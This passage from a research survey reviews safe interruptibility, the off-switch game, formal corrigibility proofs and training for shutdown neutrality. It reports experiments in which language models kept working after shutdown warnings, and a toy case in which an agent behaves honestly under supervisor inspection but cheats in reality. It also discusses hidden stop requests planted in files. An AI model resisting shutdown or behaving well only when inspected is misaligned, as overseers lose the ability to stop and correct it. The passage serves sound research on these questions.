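However, the interruptions differed somewhat from those in the theorem. The environment trapped the agent in a cell for the rest of the episode with a fixed probability of 50 per cent, whereas in the theorem a fallback policy chooses the agent's actions, with a probability that follows a schedule. To bring the test closer to the theorem, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that when an interruption replaced "left" with "up", Rainbow recorded "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left often leaves the agent stuck, and pressing the button would have looked worthwhile. They also turned off Rainbow's standard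 feature of adding up rewards over several steps, because it makes learning partly on-policy.

An engineer adding a stop button to an off-policy learner could easily get either detail wrong. The learner would still be a form of Q-learning, but it might learn to avoid the button.

### Which objective the algorithm pursues

Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies once it has converged. Leike and colleagues attributed their result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation does not hold in general. Safe-Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

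The theorem extends from interruptions to any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that depend on the agent's whole policy. Under such rules, tabular Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still converge to the best policy for the unmodified task, but algorithms that directly maximize the reward they receive have an incentive to get around the rule.

A simulated example with three states shows how far this can go. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and either way it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. Doing the task in reality earns 2 points more than doing it in the simulation. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

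Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat in both places, and had their task aborted each time. Standard Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there. An evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward, learned to behave honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that earn lower rewards are preferable, because their cheating is visible to the supervisor.

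They demonstrated a drawback of ignoring modifications in smaller versions of two of the 2017 gridworlds. In one, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it struggles to reach the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Standard Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

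An agent that plans as if its chosen actions will always take effect accepts the off switch, but for the same reason it does not protect itself from damage. A designer can get both behaviors right by presenting the whisky's effect to the learner as part of the environment and the off switch as an override, but must know in advance which changes the agent should resist.

### Other agents and memory

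The theorem also assumes that the agent learns alone. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but he is afraid to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore go faster by following too closely. Nobody has interrupted Bob's car, so making it safely interruptible on its own would not help.

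El Mhamdi and colleagues replace optimality with the condition that each update must not depend on the interruption schedule. Q-learning can meet this condition if every agent observes all the others' actions. If agents see only their own actions, Q-learning can violate the condition even in a game with a single state. The condition holds again if the agents can detect interruptions and remove the affected steps from their data.

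Interruptions can also cause problems after training. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone whose network carries a memory from one step to the next and controls how fast the drone turns. During an override, the memory keeps updating on a flight path that the network does not control. Once the network regained control, the drone was more likely to collide with other aircraft. Redesigning the memory to account for the interruption cut these collisions by 74 per cent without reducing performance on uninterrupted flights. Safe interruptibility would not have prevented these collisions, because the drone was not acting to avoid interruptions.

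### Policy gradients and language models

A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It lets the agent act, adds up the rewards that follow, and makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. In the warehouse, going out leads to a discounted reward of 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. The average of 0.45 is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the algorithm makes going out less likely, just as Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be adapted.

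Orseau and Armstrong warn that fixing the problem by deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if an operator steps in only when a robot is about to drop a box, deleting those episodes would make careless handling look better than it is.

Language models first learn to predict text, and most of the reinforcement learning that follows uses policy gradients, so the Q-learning theorem does not show that these models are safely interruptible. If operators often cut off a model's tasks during training and the unfinished tasks scored zero, training would reinforce any behaviour that made a cut-off less likely. Other researchers try to give agents a reason to accept shutdown, by making them uncertain about what people want or by rewarding neutrality.

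Several teams have tested whether language models resist shutdown by telling a finished model, whose weights no longer change, that it will be shut down or should stop. These experiments do not test the theorem, which concerns what an agent learns when somebody overrides its actions during training. A model can therefore resist shutdown without contradicting the proof, and compliance does not show that it is safely interruptible. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare how they treat the stop button.

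### Shutdown during a maths task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known experiment in 2026, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises it. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

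The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but in only 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

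Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined a similar set-up at Google DeepMind in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to comply | 100% |
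| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because this strict measure counts a model as non-compliant if it first submits its answers or saves its work. When Gemini did not comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. In 89 per cent of these cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearest instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

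This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance and that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, but it does not show that clear instructions always work. Even 1,000 compliant runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, and Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them.

In the comments on the article, one reader objected that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is already showing the worrying kind of reasoning. An explicit instruction can suppress one result of that reasoning, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. An author replied that the worst outcomes become much easier to prevent if models reliably obey limits stated in plain language. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because the model's only goal in it came from the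 prompt. A goal acquired in training might be harder to override.

### ShutdownMod

A single maths task is also a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a broader test, which inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work to see what a model does next. The team tested seven models on 150 recorded tasks and sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

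An agent should not obey every stop request, since an attacker could also write "stop now". The models could therefore have the request's digital signature checked. With this option, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without signatures. In a further test, they hid 32 shutdown requests per model in files and query results, and the right response was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

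| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

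Without signatures, low resistance can mean that a model stops for anyone who asks. Gemini obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored almost all the hidden requests but also 23 per cent of the genuine ones, which it stopped doing when it could check signatures. Much of the apparent resistance in the middle column may therefore be reasonable doubt about who sent the request.

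Doubt does not explain every case, since 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the check had confirmed the signature. These were less than 1 per cent of all responses. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work as a reason for not stopping yet. Others agreed to stop but chose "defer", which looks more like confusion about the interface. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the model issued its next command without any refusal.

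The models may also have detected that these were tests. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts received average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. The developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts from real use.

ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. A robot that stays indoors to avoid the rain would also pass, because nobody would need to interrupt it.

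## The off-switch game and proofs of corrigibility under learning error

A safely interruptible agent gains nothing by protecting or disabling its stop button. Some researchers have looked for agents that have a reason to keep the button working. One such reason is that a person who presses it may know something the agent does not. These researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction without resisting or manipulating people.

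### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot moves first and has three options. It can take a planned action immediately, bypassing the off switch; it can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0; or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

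Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, who knows which. If the robot considers the two equally likely, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because the human allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting over the best alternative |
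|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it doesn't harm her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks both benefit and harm are possible. The proof does not need a finite list of possible utilities, so moving from discrete to continuous values does not weaken this guarantee.

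The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's choice depends on the action's value. If a random fault switched off a waiting robot half the time, a robot that was 90 per cent confident its action was good would expect a payoff of 4 from waiting and 8 from acting at once, so it would bypass the switch.

### Human error and overconfidence

People also make mistakes. Let p be the robot's estimate that the action is good, with p at least 1/2, and let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice. Then

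value of acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

value of waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better only if e < 1 − p, so the robot defers only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be itself. At 90 per cent confidence, it defers to someone who errs 5 per cent of the time but not to someone who errs 15 per cent of the time.

A designer would sometimes want a robot not to defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. The danger is that the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of its actions but right only 60 per cent of the time, and its user errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts without consulting the user and earns 2 per action on average, when waiting for the user's decision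 would have earned 5.5. The theorem does not rule this out, because it takes the robot's probabilities as given.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she chooses wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45 per cent of the time when 1 point is. A robot that is 90 per cent sure its action is worth +10 would therefore bypass her.

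*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful, so designers can't simply make the robot less certain.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes a perfectly rational human whose goals the AI shares.

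In the main example of "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game", an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
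|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The pair then earn an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code at once and waits only when it has the newer code, they earn an average of 1.75, the most they can achieve without talking to each other. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without waiting for the human, even though the human never makes a mistake.

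If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she could decide correctly in all four cases. The average would rise to 2, and always waiting would again be optimal. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the assistant can always defer if the human already has all its relevant information or if it can communicate everything it observes.

An optimal assistant may defer less often when the human has somewhat more information, when the assistant has somewhat less, or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. Garber and colleagues assume a single round, no penalty for asking the human, and finitely many states, though most of their proofs also work for infinitely many. The guarantee weakens here because of how information is divided between the human and the assistant, not because of the number of states.

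### Five criteria for corrigibility

In these games, the robot defers only when it expects deferring to pay. Nate Soares and colleagues had proposed more demanding criteria in 2015. A corrigible agent, in their sense, should

1. shut down when asked,
2. not stop people from pressing the button,
3. not try to bring about its own shutdown,
4. ensure that any agents it creates are also corrigible, and
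5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer designed to make a utility-maximizing agent accept changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents what Nayebi calls the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game. In a January 2026 talk on the work, Nayebi objected that an agent that learns what people want from their behaviour has an incentive to manipulate that evidence, for example by drugging people so that they report being satisfied.

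His own agent doesn't need to infer that deference is worthwhile, because one of its five utilities rewards deference directly. The table lists the utilities in order of priority. The weights are examples chosen to meet his conditions when the task utility lies between −1 and 1.

| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 12 |
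| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would have been anyway, otherwise negative | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all the agent's messages are true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent leaves a set of other measures unchanged, otherwise down to −1 | 4 |
| Task | The ordinary usefulness of the result, between −B and B | 1 |

The measures behind the low-impact score might include whether people can still cut the power. Nayebi first compared these measures with the agent's beliefs before it acted. The version published in February 2026 compares them with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the score does not penalize the agent for changes that would have occurred anyway.

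The agent maximizes the weighted sum of the five scores. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in the order of the table, they must decrease down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

where c is the low-impact penalty closest to zero that the agent can incur. With B = 1 and c = −1, the example weights satisfy all three.

Such gaps ensure that no lower priority can outweigh a higher one. The proof compares the best total the agent could get while misbehaving with the worst it could get while behaving well.

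| Misbehaviour | Best total with it | Worst total without it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting at once or switching itself off | −5 | 1 | 6 |
| Lying while waiting | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Causing avoidable impact while waiting truthfully | 15 | 17 | 2 |

In a single round, every optimal agent therefore waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids unnecessary impact, and is as useful as possible within those limits. The comparison doesn't depend on the human's rationality or on what each player knows, so this agent would still wait in the file-deletion game, where it could also truthfully tell the human which code it had.

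This guarantee of deference is stronger than those in the earlier games, but it depends on the agent already having the right utilities. Whether the agent does any good also still depends on human judgement. In Nayebi's example, each action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but a careless overseer approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent does harm every time. To prove that people benefit on average, he assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that the expected value of shutdown is not negative.

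Nayebi argues that ordinary training can't give such guarantees because it combines all norms into one reward. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a class of environments that includes an action for overwriting future rewards with a larger constant. His own weighted sum is also a single number. He says the gaps between its weights avoid the impossibility result because the safety utilities always dominate, but no gap would stop an agent from replacing the whole sum with something larger. The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming that the utilities are fixed functions that no action can overwrite.

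### When the utilities are learned

A real agent would have to learn at least some of these utilities from data. Nayebi's second theorem allows for errors in a single round. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the three margins, then

chance of misbehaviour ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × learning error)

In the example, the first bracket is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/2, or about 0.83. With perfect planning and a learning error of 0.01, the chance of misbehaviour is at most 3.3 per cent, which is a useful bound.

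The theorem's learning error is the worst-case error of the learned total over all possible histories, but the abstract describes each utility as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average.

For example, suppose the learned total is exactly right for all but one of a million equally common histories. In that history, the agent acts without approval, and the learned total is 10 points too high. The mean-squared error is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01, which gave the earlier bound of 3.3 per cent. The uniform error is 10, which raises the bound to more than 3,300 per cent and makes it vacuous. The error may also lead the agent to misbehave. Acting without approval is worth at most −5, but it may appear to the agent to be worth 5, which is more than it is guaranteed to earn by waiting.

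Nayebi defines the planning error as the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible score on the true utilities, so assuming this error is small means assuming much of what a developer would need to establish. Developers can more easily check how well an agent plans for the utilities it has learned. But an agent that plans perfectly for those can still fall short on the true ones by up to twice the uniform learning error, so the largest learning error matters even if the formula is rewritten without it.

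### Several rounds

Nayebi's third theorem covers an agent that acts over T rounds and maximizes the discounted sum of its scores. Any agent it creates inherits the same five utilities, which satisfies the fourth criterion. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent altered by an attacker will remain corrigible.

With several rounds, an agent might accept a low safety score now to earn more later. The proof allows for the worst case, in which one changed action alters every later score by the largest possible amount. No score can exceed B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ in size, so the theorem requires every margin to be larger than

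2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. This condition is the same in the July 2025 and February 2026 versions.

A short calculation shows how restrictive it is. The low-impact margin is |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄ because |c| is at most 1. B_max is more than 4α₄, because the other three safety weights are each larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if

α₄ > 2 × 4α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

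which means that γ must be below 1/9. The other two margins lower the limit to 1/11, because they force the deference weight to be about twice α₄ or more, which makes B_max larger still.

With a discount factor of 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give very little weight to later rounds. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in earlier examples, the same reward would count for 98 per cent of an immediate one.

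Nayebi's July 2025 proof gave a limit of 1/3 for the most favourable case. He calculated that raising α₄ would increase the low-impact margin faster than the threshold. But α₄ must remain the smallest of the safety weights, so raising it eventually forces the other three up, and the threshold then rises faster than he allowed for.

For higher discount factors, he suggested clipping (capping) the rewards. Capping the task reward does not help, because the limit of 1/11 applies even when that reward is negligible. Scaling down all five utilities does not help either, because the margins and the threshold shrink in proportion.

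### A bound that grows with every round

Even for agents that meet the condition, the bound soon becomes vacuous. It multiplies the errors by a term that depends on the margins and by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ⋯ + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

This factor appears because discounting reduces the effect of later misbehaviour on the agent's score. If γ is small, an agent can misbehave in the tenth round and still have a nearly perfect discounted score, so such a score is weak evidence that it behaved well in that round.

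With γ = 0.09, just below the limit, the factor is about 12 for two rounds, 17,000 for five and 2.8 billion for ten. Lowering γ makes the factor larger, and even at γ = 0.1, slightly too high for the theorem to apply, it would be about 1.1 billion for ten rounds. The bound on ten rounds falls below 100 per cent only if the combined planning and learning error is less than one ten-billionth of B_max.

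Nayebi wrote in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, that the failure probability "degrades linearly rather than exponentially" under such errors. This is correct for a fixed number of rounds, where doubling the error doubles the bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

The July 2025 proof also contains a small gap. One line subtracts the worst possible change in later scores in full, even though later scores change only if the agent would have misbehaved. Multiplying that term by the probability of misbehaviour fixes the line and gives the bound Nayebi states.

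### Benefit and control over time

The theorem's guarantee of benefit depends on another condition that agents can hardly ever meet. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any round where the agent has behaved well, and let B be the largest task utility possible. Nayebi notes that his bound on the net benefit to people is non-vacuous when g is at least B. Since g cannot exceed B, the two must be equal, so the agent must achieve the best possible result in every such round. Even then, the formula for the permitted error contains the factor g − B, which is zero, so the agent may make no errors.

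If g is lower, the bound allows the agent to do net harm even with perfect learning and planning. For example, with B = 1, g = 0.5, γ = 0.09 and ten rounds, it guarantees only that the net benefit is at least −0.55. This happens because the proof compares the agent with immediate shutdown and allows shutdown to be worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown is worth 0, the same agent's net benefit is at least +0.55.

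The one-round theorem avoids this problem. With B = 1, g = 0.5 and the example weights, it guarantees a net benefit if the combined error is at most 0.4.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of human control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent never misbehaves, the chance that the meter exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). He correctly describes this probability as strictly bounded away from 1, but the bound is weak. For a level close to 1, it is about 95 per cent over ten rounds, and it never falls below about 61 per cent, even for a single round.

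### Would a better proof help?

These calculations show that the theorem guarantees little over many rounds, but they don't show that the agent would behave badly. The restriction on the discount factor comes from assuming that one safe choice could ruin all the agent's later scores.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary doubted that strict priorities could work when outcomes are uncertain, because almost any two actions differ slightly in how likely they are to satisfy the highest priority. The agent might therefore never consider the lower ones. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are tests of a single step and do not require long-range predictions. For example, an agent can be certain that it has waited. Only the task utility depends on the distant future, and it has the lowest priority.

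His reply suggests a better argument for the case without errors. Suppose the agent can always wait, tell the truth and cause no impact, whatever has happened before. An agent that does so gets the best safety scores in every round, so misbehaving could increase only its task score. Over all rounds, the increase is worth at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ), and the smallest possible safety loss is |c|α₄. The agent will therefore always behave well if

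|c|α₄ > 2Bα₅/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, B = 1 and c = −1, this only requires α₄ to be more than 200 times α₅. Designers can choose such weights, so a useful guarantee over many rounds seems possible if the utilities are exactly right.

The assumption that a safe choice always exists resembles the realizability condition for shields. Nayebi's one-round proof already relies on a version of it, because it assumes the agent can reduce its impact penalty to zero. This may be hard in practice, since most useful actions change something. If the agent learns its utilities from data, this argument also needs a bound on the largest error in those utilities.

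### Is the rest ordinary machine learning?

In July 2025, Nayebi argued that the remaining challenge was the ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough cases in the data and generalizing to new ones. He proposed ways to measure each utility in current language models. Developers could measure deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping, truthfulness by checking its statements against retrieved documents, and impact by the distances between its internal representations. The reward from ordinary training on human preferences could serve as the task utility.

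Part of the deference score needs no learned model, because a program can check exactly whether an agent requested approval before a tool call, much as a shield does. Truthfulness and impact are much harder to measure. The theorem requires a bound on the error in the weighted total, so accurate deference scores cannot make up for a large error in the impact score.

The main objection is that ordinary machine learning aims for a low average error, while the theorem requires the uniform accuracy that Berner and colleagues found so hard to achieve. Nayebi's companion work on the complexity of alignment supports this objection. His summary describes full coverage of a large state space as intractable and recommends concentrating on the parts that matter most for safety. That is reasonable advice for developers, but his corrigibility theorems do not cover an agent whose utilities are accurate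 only in those parts.

Nayebi listed several limits of his approach in July 2025. The proposed signals for truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. Designers have to set the weights by hand, and he suggested methods that would automatically widen the gaps between them as γ approaches 1. But his calculated threshold then rises without limit, so wider gaps would not be enough under the theorem's condition. He also wanted to connect the technical guarantees with policy requirements such as audit trails.

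His remaining limit concerns continuous actions in robotics and the huge number of possible actions in code generation. Continuous actions can undermine even the exact one-round theorem, which requires the weight α₄ to exceed 2Bα₅/|c|, where c is the smallest non-zero impact penalty. If |c| is 0.001, α₄ must be more than 2,000 times Bα₅. A smallest non-zero penalty always exists when there are finitely many possible penalties. But if a robot can move its arm by any distance, its impact may be arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no smallest penalty, and then no finite α₄ would be large enough.

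The February 2026 version offers two ways to handle very small penalties. The first rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step. This restores a smallest nonzero penalty, but the agent then treats the slightest disturbance as a full step. The second ignores all impact below a threshold. This alone does not restore a smallest nonzero penalty, because an impact just above the threshold still gets a penalty close to zero.

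Nayebi has also described the result more cautiously over time. In the July 2025 abstract, he called the framework "implementable" and described the remaining work as ordinary machine learning, but he removed both descriptions in the November revision. He said in his January 2026 talk that whether a failure probability is acceptable depends on where people deploy the agent. In the February 2026 version, he states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

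The reader who had questioned the strict priorities accepted that the formal design achieves what Nayebi intended. The reader thought the challenge was to build an actual AI that applies the four safety utilities one step at a time. The theorems describe what an agent with these utilities would do, but they do not provide a method for training one. In the summary, Nayebi likewise treats it as an open empirical question whether developers could apply the approach to current models at a reasonable cost.

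## Training agents to be neutral about shutdown, from one gridworld to language models

Nayebi's agent accepts shutdown because it has the right utilities, and his guarantee becomes vacuous if the learned utilities are badly wrong anywhere. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run, as a safeguard in case they have learned the wrong goal. A theorem shows that the optimal policies for a particular reward behave this way, and researchers have since used that reward to train tabular agents, neural networks and language models. The trained behaviour carried over fairly well at each step, but its intended consequence, that an agent won't give anything up to delay its own shutdown, has so far appeared only weakly.

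### No preference between long and short runs

A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, from its first action to its shutdown. An agent satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) if it has preferences between many trajectories of equal length but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

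Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. Under POST, it prefers a ten-minute run that makes five paperclips to a ten-minute run that makes four. But it chooses at random between either of these and a twenty-minute run that makes a million. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because the long run would need the same utility as both short runs, and the agent prefers one short run to the other. Thornley wants agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths because an agent with an ordinary utility function will nearly always care when it stops, and more time helps with many goals.

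Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed trajectory lengths. Whatever it does, it sees some chance of stopping at any given time, so it is always choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths. Thornley makes this argument in reply to the concern that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would be likely to resist shutdown half the time.

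He then assumes that an agent with no preference between the outcomes of a gamble won't give anything up to change the odds. Someone happy to choose an ice-cream flavour by spinning a wheel has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this he derives a condition he calls Neutrality. If one option is better than another at some length and no worse at any, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how the two options affect the probability of each length.

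In his main example, a paperclip agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| Action | Paperclips if it stops after step 1 | Paperclips if it stops after step 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. An agent that follows the never-pay rule compares the two actions within each column. It allows shutdown because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2, even though it gives no weight to what people want.

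### A reward for varying the length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train this behaviour, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each run is a "mini-episode", and the whole series is a "meta-episode". In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

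λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in both of the first two mini-episodes. In the third, (i − 1)/k is 1. If the agent chooses the short length again, N is 2, so the reward is multiplied by 0.9¹, or 0.9. If it chooses the long one, N is 0, so the reward is multiplied by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11.

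An agent that could remember its earlier mini-episodes would do best by following some fixed sequence of lengths. The designers prevent this by making all the mini-episodes look identical and giving the agent no memory of previous ones, so its best option is to choose at random every time. Over 64 perfect mini-episodes, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a total reward of about 19, while one that chose either length with equal probability would earn about 67 on average.

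Two scores measure the result. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, then

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average reward collected at length l) / (most the agent could collect at length l)

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose. If an agent chooses each length half the time and collects all the reward on short runs but 80 per cent on long ones, its usefulness is 0.9.

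Thornley and colleagues prove that if a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximizes expected DReST reward is maximally useful and maximally neutral. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find such a policy, or that the policy will behave the same way outside its training environment.

### From a table to unseen gridworlds

The first experiments stored the policy in a table. In the main gridworld, a run lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. The agents learned through REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. DReST works with policy gradients but not with standard Q-learning, which can't learn to choose at random. Safe interruptibility had the opposite limitation, working for Q-learning but not for policy gradients.

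After 131,072 mini-episodes, ten DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90. Ten default agents, which earned the plain value of each coin, scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents had learned to press the button about half the time, and they were only slightly less useful than the default agents.

The theorem also requires the right value of m, which designers will rarely know for a complex task. To test how much this matters, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m in another gridworld, where one coin was always worth 1 and the other anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, and a smaller λ would widen that range. A score of 0.5 means choosing one length about 89 per cent of the time, so with a rough estimate of m the agent may choose one length much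 more often than the other.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (April 2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 gridworlds, kept 96 for validation and tested on 200 that the agents had never seen. They used two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. The results table shows averages over five training runs, measured on the unseen gridworlds.

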